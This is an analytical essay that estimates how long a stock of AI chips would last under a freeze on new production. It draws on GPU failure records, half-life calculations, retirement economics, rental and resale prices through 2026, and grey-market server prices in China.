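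The longest record comes from Titan. The *GATE* model's rate of 0.3 a year is based on an average life of 2.8 years, a figure that makes Titan's GPUs look much less durable.

The underlying data, which Ostrouchov and colleagues published in 2020, can be read differently. *SSH-Net* uses a cleaned version with 19,319 GPUs and looks at the first failure of each. For 3,093 GPUs this was a double-bit memory error, and for 1,127 it was a lost connection to the host computer ("falling off the bus"). About 22% therefore had a recorded failure, and 78% had none before they left service or the machine shut down.

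If every GPU without a failure had run for the full seven years, the failure rate would have been about 3.5% a year. The true rate was higher, because some GPUs were in service for less time. Estimating the rate from the average lifetime of only the failed GPUs would overstate it. Survival analysis avoids this by also counting the time that each surviving GPU ran.

Even these first failures were not all permanent losses. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the two error types as errors that can lead to replacement.

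Titan's GPUs also differed from one another, so *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analysed only an older batch to avoid large biases in its estimates. A bad batch can largely determine the average failure rate of a whole machine, and an exempted stock might contain one too. Titan therefore shows what can go wrong, but a rate of 0.3 a year is a poor default for modern chips.

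### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

Many articles say that data centre GPUs last only one to three years. Kshirsagar's Princeton CITP essay *Lifespan of AI Chips* says that technical analyses have "converged" on this range, but on physical wear it cites only an unnamed Google architect. The architect reportedly said that GPUs in use 60–70% of the time last one to two years, or three at most, because of thermal and electrical stress.

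BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* traces the quotation to a post on X by the account Tech Fund. It adds that GPUs under a lighter load would last five years at most. Neither article gives a chip model, a fleet size or a count of failures to support the architect's figures.

Kshirsagar's range also accounts for obsolescence, since Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times faster than the H100. That may be a fair argument about company profits, which are his subject, but it would not hold under a strict freeze.

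The field data do not fit such short physical lives. If GPUs lasted two years at most, nearly all of Delta's A100s should have failed permanently within 895 days, but the operators replaced only four. Delta's average load was a little below the architect's 60–70%, which could hardly explain so large a difference. Meta's H100s were more heavily loaded. If they lasted two years on average and failed at a steady rate, about 1,200 would have failed permanently during the 54-day Llama 3 run. Meta recorded 220 interruptions from GPUs and their memory, including those caused by temporary faults.

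Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, has given a very different account. He said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still running at 100% utilisation, according to BGR, which cites the trade publication Data Centre Dynamics. A named executive's statement is better evidence than an anonymous post, and it shows that some AI chips survive for eight years in heavy use. But TPUs are not GPUs, and Google benefits from a reputation for durable chips. Vahdat was also describing only the surviving chips, and did not say how many of the original ones had already failed.

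France's Jean Zay supercomputer is a more ordinary example. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, report that the centre uses GPUs intensively for five to six years, with the machines busy 85–94% of the time, then moves them to lighter work for "several additional years". To spread manufacturing emissions over the equipment's life, the study assumes six years of intensive use and four of lighter use.

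The first five or six years reflect the centre's practice, but the ten-year total is partly an assumption. Jean Zay has had its H100s only since 2024, so nobody knows yet whether they will last ten years. Still, the centre expects far more than three years from its chips, even though it can buy newer ones.

### From a failure rate to a half-life

If a stock loses chips at a constant rate, the number left after t years is

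S(t) = S₀ × exp(−λt)

S₀ is the number of chips at the start and λ is the attrition rate. Half the stock is gone after ln 2 ÷ λ years, or about 0.69 ÷ λ. The share lost in the first year is less than λ because the stock shrinks during the year. For example, when λ is 0.33, the share lost is 28%.

| Attrition rate λ | Half-life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 95% | 90% |
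| 5% | 14 years | 78% | 61% |
| 9% | 8 years | 64% | 41% |
| 33% | 2 years | 19% | 4% |

The 33% row corresponds to an average life of three years, roughly the best case implied by the unnamed architect's statement. The 9% row comes from counting every GPU interruption in the Llama 3 run as a permanent loss. The 1% row is a little above the replacement rates on Delta and in the V100 cluster, and the 5% row allows for harder use and some bad batches.

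The evidence favours an annual failure rate between 1% and 5% for the first several years. At that rate, a treaty that relied on wear alone would leave an incumbent with at least three-quarters of its chips after five years.

### Spares, salvage and slower clocks

An owner who could not buy new chips would work harder to save old ones. If GPUs fail at a rate f and the owner returns a fraction r of them to service, then

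λ = f × (1 − r)

If GPUs fail at the Llama 3 rate of 9% a year and simple restarts fix 73% of them, the share in the study that *Leto* cites, attrition falls to about 2.4% a year. The half-life rises to 29 years, even without any repairs. This is only a rough illustration, because the 73% covers failures of every kind, but it shows how strongly the result depends on r.

Salvaged parts raise r further. A technician can take memory or power components from a dead GPU to fix another, as a repair trade in China already does. Many repairs don't need GPU parts. Seven of the eight components that Cao and colleagues replaced were CPUs and network cards, which would probably remain available under a cap on AI chips unless the treaty also limited spare parts.

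Spare GPUs keep the number of chips in operation steady for a while, though they don't prevent failures. An owner with 10,000 chips who runs 9,500 and keeps 500 as spares can replace every loss for about five years if annual attrition is 1%, and for about one year if it is 5%.

Operators already hold such reserves to cover downtime. Cao and colleagues kept 10% extra GPUs. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 of Delta's H100s. They found that keeping the job running 99.9% of the time would take 31 more, about 5%, if recovery from each failure took 2.2 hours. If recovery took five minutes, 2% would be enough. Faster recovery would therefore let an owner use some of its spare chips.

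Slower clock speeds could reduce f itself. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can usually run at a lower voltage. If an owner cuts both by 10%, power falls by about 27% (0.9³ = 0.73) while peak speed falls by only 10%. The chip then runs cooler and, under the Arrhenius model, ages more slowly. There is little direct evidence of how many years this adds to an AI chip's life, and the gain may be small, since Zhu and colleagues' data show no strong link between temperature and memory errors.

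### Failure in old age

Reliability engineers describe a "bathtub curve", in which failures are common at first, then rare for a long time, then common again as parts wear out. Delta's A100s showed the early drop. After that, their error rate followed no clear trend during the 895 days, so they had probably not reached the final rise.

How long a stock lasts depends heavily on when attrition rises. Suppose attrition is 1% a year for eight years and then jumps to 20% (invented figures). The stock still has 92% of its chips after eight years but only 41% after twelve, and it falls to half in its twelfth year. A constant 1% would give an implausible half-life of 69 years.

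The evidence on age is much weaker beyond about eight years. Titan ran for nearly seven years, the second-hand V100s' design was six to eight years old when they were tested, and Google's TPUs had reached seven or eight years. The ten-year figure for Jean Zay is only a planning assumption.

Most of an exempted stock's computing power would be in fairly new chips when a freeze began. If the computing power of chips sold had grown 2.5-fold a year until then, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2024, about 84% of the stock's computing power would be in chips less than two years old. Even if chips began to wear out at eight years old, these would not reach that age until at least six years into the freeze.

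## How newer chips make older ones uneconomic

AI chips often leave service while they still work. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, set retirement dates in August and September 2023 for its machines with Nvidia K80, P100 and P40 chips, seven to nine years after those designs came out. For its V100 machines it set September 2025, about seven and a half years after launch. Ornncompute, writing in *On GPU Depreciation*, the blog of a firm that trades computing power, gives these dates and argues that new technology reduces a chip's value far more than hardware failure does. A freeze would keep that new technology out, so it matters how newer chips push old ones out of use.

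### The retirement rule

The test for economic life, p × q > c, is equivalent to p > c ÷ q. A chip stays economic only while the price of a unit of work exceeds the chip's running cost for that unit.

Now suppose that anyone can buy as many new chips as they like. A new chip also has a capital cost, k, which is its purchase price spread over the hours it will run, plus a return for the investor. While p is higher than a new chip's full cost per unit of work, investors can profit by installing more of them. The extra supply pushes p down until it equals that full cost. At that price, the owner of an old chip should retire it when

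c(old) ÷ q(old) > [k + c(new)] ÷ q(new)

Only the right side includes a purchase price, so a new chip makes an old one uneconomic only if its purchase price and running costs together are less than the old chip's running costs for the same work.

With steady progress, this takes a predictable time. Let a be running cost as a share of full cost when the chip is new, and g the yearly gain in the work that a dollar buys. The owner should retire the chip after

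t = ln(1 ÷ a) ÷ ln(1 + g) years

Epoch AI estimates that g has averaged 49% since 2023, with gains of 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly a doubling each year since, as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of storage and computing costs, finds that the price of a given computing speed falls 30% a year in a standard 16-bit format, or 41% a year if each chip uses the lowest precision it supports.

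| Yearly gain in work per dollar | Retirement if running cost is 10% of full cost | Retirement if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 69% (prices fall 41%) | 4.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 49% (Epoch AI) | 5.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 43% (prices fall 30%) | 6.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 10% (invented) | 24 years | 17 years |
| 0% | never | never |

The lifetimes in the first three rows are close to those that companies use in their accounts. They are probably a little too short, because the formula assumes that the full cost of computing falls as fast as chip prices, but buildings and staff do not get cheaper every year.

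### Testing the rule on the A100, H100 and B200

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2024. The speeds below and the A100's launch price come from Cao and colleagues. The H100 price is Epoch AI's figure for 2025, and the B200 price is from *To Store or To Regenerate?*. The power figures in the table are the maximum draw of Nvidia's eight-chip servers divided by eight. The A100 server draws up to 6.5 kW, and Nvidia gives 10.2 kW for the H100 server and 14.3 kW for the B200 server.

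| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Power, with share of server (kW) | 0.81 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Price of the chip | $12,000 | $26,000 | $40,000 |
| Speed per kW | 384 | 776 | 1,259 |
| Speed per $1,000 | 26 | 38 | 56 |

Per kilowatt, the H100 is twice as fast as the A100, and the B200 is 1.6 times as fast as the H100. Per dollar, each generation is about 1.5 times as fast as the one before. The gains per kilowatt fit the longer record in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a rate that doubles efficiency every two years.

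If electricity costs 8 cents per kWh and cooling adds 10% to the power, an A100 uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour, and an H100, at about 1.4 kW including cooling, uses 11 cents. A B200 costs a large cloud company $1.73 an hour in total, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar*, a page of results from a semiconductor research firm. At peak speed, the work done in one hour at 1,000 trillion operations per second costs 23 cents of electricity on an A100, 11 cents on an H100, and 77 cents in total on a new B200. On these figures, the B200 is far too expensive to justify retiring either older chip.

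But peak speed can be a poor guide to real work. Cao and colleagues found that a B200 ran a 70-billion-parameter language model 1.9 times as fast as an H100 on long prompts with short answers, even though the B200 had newer software. NVIDIA (2024) had projected gains of 3 times in training and 15 times in inference. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found that a 27-billion-parameter model did 1.6 times as many hours of economically useful work per unit of energy on a B200 as on an H100, though the margins of error overlap.

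SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip Comparison* shows much larger gains on DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese language model. A B200 produces 7.1 times as many tokens (word fragments) as an H100 when each user receives 45 tokens a second, and 10 times as many when each user receives 71. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with the GB200, which links 72 chips of the B200's generation in one rack.

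From these results we can calculate, for each job, the hourly running cost above which an owner should stop using an H100. The last column below gives this limit, which is the H100's hourly output multiplied by the newer chip's full cost per token. The calculation uses SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.17 an hour for the full cost of an H100.

| Job and newer chip | Full cost per million tokens, newer chip | Same, H100 | Highest running cost at which the H100 is worth using |
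|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7, GB200 | $0.06 | $0.19 | 37 cents an hour |
| DeepSeek R1 at 45 tokens a second, B200 | $0.092 | $0.44 | 24 cents |
| DeepSeek R1 at 71 tokens a second, B200 | $0.17 | $1.16 | 17 cents |
| DeepSeek R1, slow responses, GB200 | $0.082 | $0.59 | 16 cents |
| DeepSeek R1, faster responses, GB200 | $0.091 | $1.45 | 7 cents |
| DeepSeek R1, fastest responses, GB200 | $0.11 | $2.18 | 6 cents |

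Electricity for an H100 costs 11 cents an hour. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the economics of inference, adds yearly maintenance of 3% of the purchase price, which is another 9 cents an hour for a $26,000 chip. At about 20 cents an hour in total, an H100 is still worth using for the first two jobs but is too expensive for the other four. For the last two, its electricity alone costs more than the full cost of doing the same work on a GB200. Those last two results slightly overstate the H100's electricity cost, since a chip that serves few users at once draws less than its maximum power.

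An H100 that can no longer compete at serving DeepSeek R1 quickly can still run MiniMax or give slower responses. Newer chips take over one kind of work at a time, and owners retire an old chip only when no remaining job covers its running cost.

### When a site is short of power

A data centre that cannot get more electricity has another reason to remove a working chip, since every kilowatt the chip uses is unavailable to a newer one. Let w be the power a chip draws, including cooling. The owner should replace the old chip when

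[p × q(new) − c(new) − k] ÷ w(new) > [p × q(old) − c(old)] ÷ w(old)

The left side is zero if the price of work has fallen to a new chip's full cost, as it does when supply is unlimited. The power-limited rule therefore matters only when a shortage of electricity keeps new chips from coming online and holds the price above that level.

The table shows hourly earnings per kilowatt at two hypothetical prices for the unit of work used earlier. Earnings are shown after electricity costs for the A100 and H100, and after full costs for the B200.

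| Price per unit of work | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | $0.34 | $0.77 | $0.49 |
| $2.00 | $0.62 | $1.33 | $1.41 |

At $1.20, the owner should replace A100s with B200s and keep the H100s. The A100's output is worth five times its electricity, so the owner would keep it if power were unlimited. At $2.00, the owner should replace the H100s too, though the gain is small. In these examples, the power limit leads the owner to retire chips long before the ordinary retirement rule would.

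At the end of 2025, however, an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour and an A100 for about $1.35, which is roughly $1.50 an hour per kilowatt of power in both cases. An owner short of power would have gained nothing by swapping A100s for H100s, even if the H100s had been free. Customers were paying only about 55% more for an H100, although its rated speed is three times as high.

### Rents and resale prices to the end of 2025

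H100 rents fell about 70%, from a peak of more than $8 an hour to around $2.50, according to Princeton CITP. The $2.10 and $1.35 figures are from the price tracker Silicon Data for 17 December 2025.

Second-hand prices fell further. Cao and colleagues collected eBay prices for two chips and compared them with launch prices. The V100 with 16 GB of memory cost $10,000 in May 2018 and $60 in March 2026, a fall of 99.4%. The A100 with 40 GB fell from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900, or 84.2%. They fitted both sets of prices with the formula

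P(t) = P₀ × exp(−(t ÷ τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, t is the time since release, and τ is the time it takes the chip to fall to 37% of its launch price. For the V100, τ is 48.3 months and β is 2.43. For the A100, τ is 61.7 months and β is 4.66.

If the exponent β is 1, a chip loses the same percentage of its remaining value every month, and if β is above 1, that percentage rises with age. On the fitted curve, a V100 was losing about 5% of its value a month at four years old and about 13% at eight. Cao and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with chips becoming obsolete as newer generations come out.

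The curves are much less useful for prediction. The data begin only three to four years after each release, so the early part of each curve is guesswork. Extending the A100 curve by two years gives an implausible price of about $10 in March 2028, well below what a V100 sells for now. Price also depends heavily on memory. The same study lists a used A100 with 80 GB at $5,800, three times the price of the 40 GB version.

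### Running a large model on discarded V100s

Old chips can still run large language models. Cao and colleagues ran Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model on $60 second-hand V100s. The model takes up about 140 GB in 16-bit numbers and each card had 16 GB, so the team split the model by layer over as many as 80 cards, with each card passing its result to the next. The servers' ordinary processors handled the transfers, so the GPUs could keep computing while data was sent.

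The cluster of 128 V100s produced 1,512 tokens a second on long prompts with short answers, while eight B200s produced 37,045. But the V100 cluster cost about $22,000, including all its other parts, and the B200 system cost $600,000.

Whether the V100s are worth running depends mostly on the price of electricity. At the US price of 12 cents per kWh, their electricity cost $0.20 per million tokens. The full cost of a new B200 system over three years was $0.18 per million tokens, so under the retirement rule the V100s should be retired. At the Chinese price of 5.6 cents, the V100s' electricity cost $0.07 and the B200 system cost $0.17, so the V100s are worth keeping. They are also worth keeping at the US price to run a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. The V100 figures are probably too favourable, because they imply that each card drew less than 80 watts, which seems low for a busy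 GPU.

The US result also holds only if token prices have fallen to the cost of new chips. Cao and colleagues note that the cloud company Together AI was charging $0.88 per million tokens for a model of this size. At that price, even the V100s in the United States could earn four times the cost of their electricity. Token prices also have to cover staff, software and idle hours, but competition had clearly not yet pushed them down to the hardware cost.

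V100s would do much worse at training, which requires chips to exchange far more data. A V100 can exchange 300 GB a second with its neighbours, compared with 900 GB for an H100.

### The resale dispute

When critics question how long its chips last, Nvidia points to the second-hand market. It argues that its chips move from training to inference, and then to other work such as scientific computing, and that this reuse supports their resale value.

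Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, accepts the logic but doubts that the market works this way. Writing for Princeton CITP in December 2025, he set out three tests that he thinks the market fails: there must be enough buyers for old chips, new chips must not arrive faster than those buyers can absorb the old ones, and rental prices must show strong demand.

He compares Nvidia's data centre revenue of more than $115 billion a year with a much smaller market for used chips. Most businesses rent AI services from the large cloud companies, and a buyer of used H100s would also need power, cooling and skilled staff. This is a problem for an owner who has to sell, but a large cloud company can instead use its old chips to run inference for the businesses that rent from it. Some specialist GPU clouds assume shorter lives than the usual six years. theCUBE Research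 lists four years for Nebius and five for Lambda Labs, though CoreWeave uses six.

Kshirsagar bases his argument about new supply on a comparison with cars. When Tesla cut the prices of its new cars, used ones lost 25–30% of their value a year, because few people will buy an old car for the price of a new one. Nvidia can have the same effect without cutting prices, since each generation does more work for the money. He is right that this lowers what people will pay for an H100, but a lower price does not put a chip out of use and may even bring in new users. *Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye* (2025) found that an eight-A100 machine answered 1.72 times as many database queries per dollar as an eight-H100 machine on Azure, because the H100 machine cost about three times as much to rent.

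Kshirsagar's reading of the rental market is the weakest part of his case. He writes that H100 and A100 rents had fallen to "their OpEx + a small margin", meaning that customers paid little more than the cost of keeping the machines on. But at 8 cents per kWh, an H100's electricity costs 11 cents an hour, about a nineteenth of the $2.10 rent, and the ratio is the same for the A100.

Higher power prices would not close the gap between what an H100 rents for and what it costs to run. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that electricity at new AI sites costs between 14 and 21 cents per kWh, depending on the site's size. At 21 cents, an H100 would cost about 38 cents an hour to run, including maintenance. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists rental software, security and monitoring among cloud companies'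 other expenses. These extras would have to total about $1.70 an hour to bring running costs near rents, but SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of an H100, including the chip itself, at $1.17 an hour.

The rents look much closer to the full cost of owning an H100. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a paper on the cost of AI agents, calculates that buying and powering one costs $1.89 an hour, and it found H100s for rent at $1.87. Competition among people who can all buy chips should push rents to about that level. Companies that bought H100s hoping for $8 rents may well have lost money, but those chips were far from retirement. Rents did not keep falling in 2026. *AquiLLM* (2026) reports that specialist clouds listed H100s at $2 to $3.50 an hour that September.

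Other analysts also disagree about how long H100s make money. In a note reported by Fortune (2025), investment researchers at Alpine Macro say fears about depreciation are overstated. They say inference can often run on a larger number of old chips instead of fewer new ones, and that software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates is more pessimistic. He calculates that an H100 earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, according to *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (Tully, 2026).

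The loss Brightman calculates includes a yearly share of the purchase price and the cost of capital, which the retirement rule leaves out. If he spread the $26,000 purchase price over five years, that alone would add $5,200 a year to the chip's costs. A chip that loses $4,400 after that charge still brings in more than it costs to run, so switching it off would increase the owner's loss.

### What is left without new chips

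Under a strict freeze, nobody can buy new chips, so an owner deciding whether to retire an old chip no longer compares it with a new one. As in the original test, the owner keeps running the chip as long as its output is worth more than its power and repairs.

Efficient chips can push out inefficient ones only if there are enough of them to do all the work. The B200s already in service would still produce tokens more cheaply than V100s, but their number would be fixed. Once they were all busy, customers who wanted more tokens would have to pay enough to keep the older chips running.

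Power shortages would also be less likely to force old chips out of use, because companies could keep building power plants while the number of chips stayed the same or fell. Until the new plants were running, owners short of power would still switch off their least efficient chips first.

Software would keep improving, but this would not always help older chips. If it doubled the output of every chip and demand did not grow, the price of a token would fall and older chips would be no more profitable. Improvements that only work on newer designs, such as those that rely on very low-precision arithmetic, would make older chips less competitive. Demand for AI would have to grow along with efficiency to keep the whole stock in use.

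An H100 that costs 20 cents an hour to run would be worth running until its rent had fallen 90% from the December 2025 level. At the December 2025 rent, it earns about $1.90 an hour after running costs, or $16,600 in a year of constant use. If the chip broke and its owner could not replace it, any repair that cost less than $16,600 and kept it running for another year would pay for itself.

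## What happened to old chips when new ones were scarce

Through 2025, old AI chips lost value as newer ones arrived, but in 2026 customers began paying more to rent the old ones. Chipmakers could not keep up with demand, and companies that could not get new chips competed for models from 2020 and 2022. No law capped production, but outside China, the 2026 shortage is the closest example so far of what a cap would do to old chips. China is a closer example because US export controls limit which chips can legally reach it.

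### Rents from October 2025 to December 2026

Cloud companies and their customers negotiate most rental contracts privately, so an H100 has no single market price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) introduces an index of prices for one-year H100 contracts, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis takes the middle half of the answers and checks them against real deals, some of which it arranges itself. On this index, the price of an hour on an H100 rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

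Companies that rent chips by the hour tend to change their prices rarely, so in a shortage they run out of chips before they raise prices. By March, SemiAnalysis found no spare hourly capacity for any type of GPU. Some owners were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate agreed two or three years earlier. AI developers were also renewing their old clusters, which kept those chips off the market.

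Rents kept rising after March, but the size of the rise depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of transactions at specialist cloud companies with the median of 36 advertised prices, both from the same week in October.

| Date | What the figure measures | H100, per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
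| December 2025 | Silicon Data's rental tracker | $2.10 | Silicon Data |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2026 | Transactions | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | Advertised prices | $3.53 | EconoTimes |

The rise from the March contract price to October is either 17% or 50%, depending on which October figure is used, so it is safer to follow one series. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did so with figures from Ornn Data, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports. Between January and late October 2026, H100 rents rose 35%, and even the A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Every model in the series rented for 9% to 143% more than if its rent had declined steadily over a six-year life.

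The shortage raised rents for old chips, but rents for newer chips rose much more. In the same series, B200 rents rose 120% and H200 rents 160%. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, so customers were probably paying for the memory. The ratio of B200 rent to H100 rent rose 63% between January and October.

Multi-year contracts also became more expensive. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that customers renewing such contracts for Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Doubling is the best case for the owner, and it would be most likely for contracts signed near the 2025 low in rates.

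Resale prices are harder to interpret. Multiplayer.it (2026), an Italian technology site, cites Silicon Data's finding that used A100s and H100s were worth well above their value under equal yearly depreciation over three or five years. An A100 bought at launch in 2020 would have reached zero by then on either schedule, so any resale price would be above that. Silicon Data's figure for the B200, which came out in 2024, is more striking because buyers were paying 158% of the chip's original price.

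The shortage showed its first signs of easing in late November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the newer B300 at $10.85, with H100 and H200 rents still rising that week. Another tracker, Liquid Compute, had the B300 at $7.19, down from $7.72 in October. SpaceX, which rents out chips in its data centres, cut its hourly price for small groups of B200s and B300s from about $15 to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis note described in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). SpaceX was also offering a cluster of 50,000 H200s at about $5 an hour, because Anthropic might not renew its contract for them.

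Analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX was lowering small customers' prices to what large ones already paid, and saw no collapse. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large clusters that can train models (IT之家, *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁*, 2026). Musk had an interest in saying this because SpaceX had chips to rent out. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed that Anthropic was leaving.

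### Why new chips ran short

Demand grew quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise in rents to AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more tokens than a chat. Image and video generation also increased demand.

Factories could not respond as quickly. In *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues that electricity was the most common limit on new computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production became the tightest limit in 2026. TSMC's most heavily used production lines for AI chips went from about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to about 100% by the end of that year. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and TSMC and the main memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022,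 partly to avoid overbuilding again as they had after the pandemic.

Memory was just as scarce. The price of some types rose more than 600% during 2025. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips takes three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it means making much less ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis adds that server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new installations. These delays and cancellations made the rental shortage worse.

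A shortage of power can lead operators to remove old chips from a modern site, but old chips can stay in use at older sites that cannot house new ones. An air-cooled A100 server fits in older halls built for about 20 kW per rack, while a rack of Blackwell GB200s draws 120 to 140 kW and needs liquid cooling. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* argues that this keeps A100s in service, because their owners cannot install Blackwell racks without rebuilding the halls.

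### An old chip's competition becomes more expensive

When the supply of new chips is unlimited, an old chip has to compete with the full cost of a new one. SemiAnalysis put that cost at $1.73 an hour for a B200 at a large cloud company. In late November 2026, customers were paying about $9.52 an hour to rent one, so buyers could not install as many B200s as they wanted. For customers who had to rent, an H100 therefore competed with the B200's rental price rather than its cost.

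When running the language model DeepSeek R1, one B200 does the work of about 7 to 10 H100s, depending on how many tokens a second each user receives. For each job, an hour on an H100 is worth at most the cost of an hour on a B200 divided by that ratio.

| DeepSeek R1 job | Limit when a B200 costs $1.73 an hour | Limit when it rents for $9.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 tokens a second | 24 cents | $1.34 |
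| 71 tokens a second | 17 cents | 95 cents |

An H100 costs about 20 cents an hour to run. At the lower B200 price, it isn't worth running for the faster job, but at the November B200 rent of $9.52, it is worth nearly five times its running cost on that job, even though the chip itself hasn't changed. The November figure comes from an index of implied prices, and a lower measure would reduce the limits on what an H100 is worth. Even if a B200 rented for $5, though, the H100 would still be worth running for both jobs.

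Meanwhile, token prices had dropped nearly 60% since May, according to Kress. After a 60% fall in price, a chip must produce 2.5 times as many tokens an hour to earn the same revenue. Better software can account for part of such an increase. Customers also moved to smaller, cheaper models, which produce more tokens an hour on the same chip. Gavin Baker, a technology investor quoted by Multiplayer.it, thinks this shift is why old GPUs became more valuable.

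### What the owners and sellers said

Mark Zuckerberg said on the 12 October episode of *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast by the Stripe co-founder John Collison, that with computing power still in short supply, even H100s had gained value over the past year. He added that Meta would probably keep using GPUs after writing off their full cost. Feeley, a Substack author, transcribes the passage, in which Zuckerberg was explaining why Meta prefers to own its data centres. Meta's profits also benefit from its assumption that most of its servers last five and a half years, and rising H100 values make that assumption look safer.

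Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further at the company's GTC conference in Berlin, where he said that what people used to consider a four-year cycle is probably eight years, and perhaps more, according to Multiplayer.it. His reasons were that Nvidia keeps improving the software for chips it has already sold, and that so many companies can use its chips that an owner can always find another customer. Both reasons concern demand rather than how long the hardware survives. Huang also has an interest in the longer estimate, because he sells the chips and a buyer who expects eight years of income can justify paying a higher price than one who expects four.

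On Microsoft's earnings call in October, Satya Nadella said the company was getting more out of its existing infrastructure by improving its data centres, hardware, software and models, according to ServerNews' *Microсoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. His example was a rise of more than 50% in one quarter in the throughput of its Copilot AI assistant, but that figure does not separate old chips from new ones. Microsoft also had good reason to tell investors that its data centres were productive, because it was defending very high spending on them.

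Musk told SpaceX investors that customers were renting H100s for more than when the chips were new. This may be true of particular contracts, but not of the market as a whole, since H100 rents had peaked at more than $8 an hour.

Owners' behaviour is better evidence. CNAS quotes Meta's explanation for keeping some older data centres open longer than planned: "New server procurement cannot keep pace with demand growth in the near term." Owners would probably do the same under a cap. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, has signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that prices for older designs were as high as they were years ago, or higher.

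By 2029 the A100 design will be nine years old, though the chips in CoreWeave's contract may be younger. The customer evidently expects A100s to be useful until then, and CoreWeave expects to keep enough of them working. Contracts like this also protect the owner's income if rents fall before 2029. But CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said only a very small share of its capacity was coming up for renewal, so high renewal prices applied to few of its chips.

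### China under US export controls

Nvidia cannot legally ship its best chips to China, so Chinese buyers get them through smugglers and resellers. The prices below are for a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Some come from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which collects figures from the South China Morning Post, Reuters and the Financial Times. The rest come from *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing.

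| Date | Price of an eight-chip B300 server in China |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan |
| June 2026 | more than 8 million yuan |
| September 2026 | more than 15 million yuan |
| 10 October 2026 | more than 17 million yuan |
| Early December 2026 | about 22 million yuan ($3 million) |

Estimates of the markup over US prices vary with the US price used. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports a markup of five to six times, based on a US price of $500,000 to $600,000. Freedom Bunker uses US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million and calculates a markup of 2.5 to 4 times.

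Many of the Chinese offers may not be real. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300 servers in Shenzhen without completing a sale. When he went to a hotel where a seller was supposed to be staying, he found forty or fifty other middlemen. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* also warns that online sellers may be scammers. The price also covers legal risk and several layers of brokers, so it overstates what the computing power alone is worth.

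At US rates, $3 million would rent eight B300s continuously for about six years. Freedom Bunker says this is probably longer than the chips will last, and that buyers accept the price only because they would otherwise have no computing power. Judging by failure records from data centres, most of the chips would probably still work after six years. A buyer who expected Chinese rents to stay high for that long could therefore be making a reasonable investment.

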